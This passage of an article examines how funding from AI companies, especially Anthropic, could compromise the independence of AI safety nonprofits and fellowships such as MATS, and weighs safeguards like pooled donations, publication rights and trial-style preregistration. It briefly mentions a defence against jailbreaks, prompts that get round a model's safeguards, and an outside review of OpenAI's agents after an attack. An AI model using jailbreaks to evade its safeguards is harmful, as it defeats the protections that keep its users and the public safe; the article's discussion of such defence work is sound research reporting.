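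The post's author expects organisations such as Coefficient Giving to handle much of this new money, and Berger also expects the AI boom to bring a surge of giving. MATS could then keep receiving grants from the same funder while more and more of the money came from Anthropic shares, so its dependence on one foundation would also be dependence on an AI company.

The author makes three predictions so that readers can check the argument in five years: money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits; groups that recommend binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than average; and METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or other sources outside industry. The author admits to having no baseline figures, and slow growth could have other causes,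 such as weak work or bad management. Even so, the predictions are more useful than most claims about capture because they can be tested.

### The case for working inside

AI companies can reply that somebody has to do safety work inside the companies that build the models. Only employees can change how a company trains a model before release, and they are usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong. Research done inside a company also reaches products faster. One Anthropic fellow developed a quick way to block new "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, using only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the protections on its more capable models. An outsider could have published the same method, but a company would still have had to choose to adopt it.

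Kidd also argues that if one company sells a model that is nearly as good as the best and clearly safer, regulators can ask why the others haven't done the same. To make such a model, the company needs safety researchers on its staff. Kidd doesn't think this argument excuses the current race between companies, which he calls very reckless, and he believes that governments will have to solve the problem. Anthropic's explanation for its fellowship was more modest. At the launch, it wrote that many talented people wanted to do safety research but didn't know how to enter the field, and that supporting them would speed up work on the company's priorities.

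However, insiders have influence only while managers want to listen. The Superalignment team had famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it lasted less than a year. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much good insiders do, because the best result may be a dangerous release that never happened. Insiders can sincerely believe they influenced a decision that the company would have made anyway.

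The value of a hire also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, as with displacement in the wider field. If Anthropic could fill a safety post with someone equally good, a researcher who leaves a small nonprofit for it adds little to the company and may seriously harm the nonprofit. The case for joining is much stronger for people with rare skills, or for posts that a company would otherwise leave empty.

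### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is to spread the funding among more donors. Longview Philanthropy runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools gifts from more than 2,000 people. Longview asks whether each project would benefit from diverse funding, because it says support from many individuals can help an organisation show its independence from large funders and industry. Longview made this argument in an appeal for donations, and it offered no evidence that groups with pooled funding publish more unwelcome findings.

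Pooling also leaves the choice of projects to a few people, in this case Longview's staff. It helps only if the donors have different interests, unlike the tobacco companies that jointly funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. To bring its main funders' share below half without cutting its 2025 budget, MATS would have needed about $10.4 million from other donors, but it raised less than $0.9 million from them.

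A neutral host can partly separate fellows from the company that pays them. Constellation hosts both companies' fellows in Berkeley and handles applications for Anthropic's programme. Fellows there meet people from several organisations every day, which should make it easier to find a job elsewhere. But Anthropic's staff still propose the projects and mentor the fellows, and Constellation needs the companies' business. MATS is more independent, since it pays its fellows from other sources and a committee helps choose its mentors. However, its stream with Anthropic mentors works much like Anthropic's own fellowship. Nobody has compared the findings of fellows with similar mentors under the two arrangements.

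Publication rights could protect fellows more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their fellows to produce something like a paper, but neither company promises in its announcement that fellows may publish whatever they find. A firm rule would state how long the company could review a paper and limit its objections to security and confidential information. Under the Mellon Institute's contract, arbitrators could extend a company's delay indefinitely, which shows why the time limit matters. Even a good rule would protect only finished work, so it would not help a fellow whose mentor steered the project away from an awkward question early on.

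Conflict-of-interest policies are easier to adopt. MATS publishes one, as well as a whistleblower policy. The post on capture asks whether Coefficient Giving has such rules and whether it requires grantees to diversify. Disclosure at least lets readers judge a tie, as they can with Berger's, but it often works badly in practice, as the many undisclosed ties in social media research show.

Giving fellows access to companies without hiring them may be more promising. METR was able to examine OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, so companies could also give other outsiders limited access to internal records, under a contract that guarantees publication. Fellows could then study questions that now require a job at the company. However, one investigation is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI was already under pressure to cooperate after a public incident.

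The best evidence for any safeguard comes from medicine, where the effect of company sponsorship seems to have shrunk after journals made researchers register drug trials in advance. Fellowships could easily copy this rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS could publish each project's question and mentor when it begins, and outsiders could then see which projects never led to a paper.
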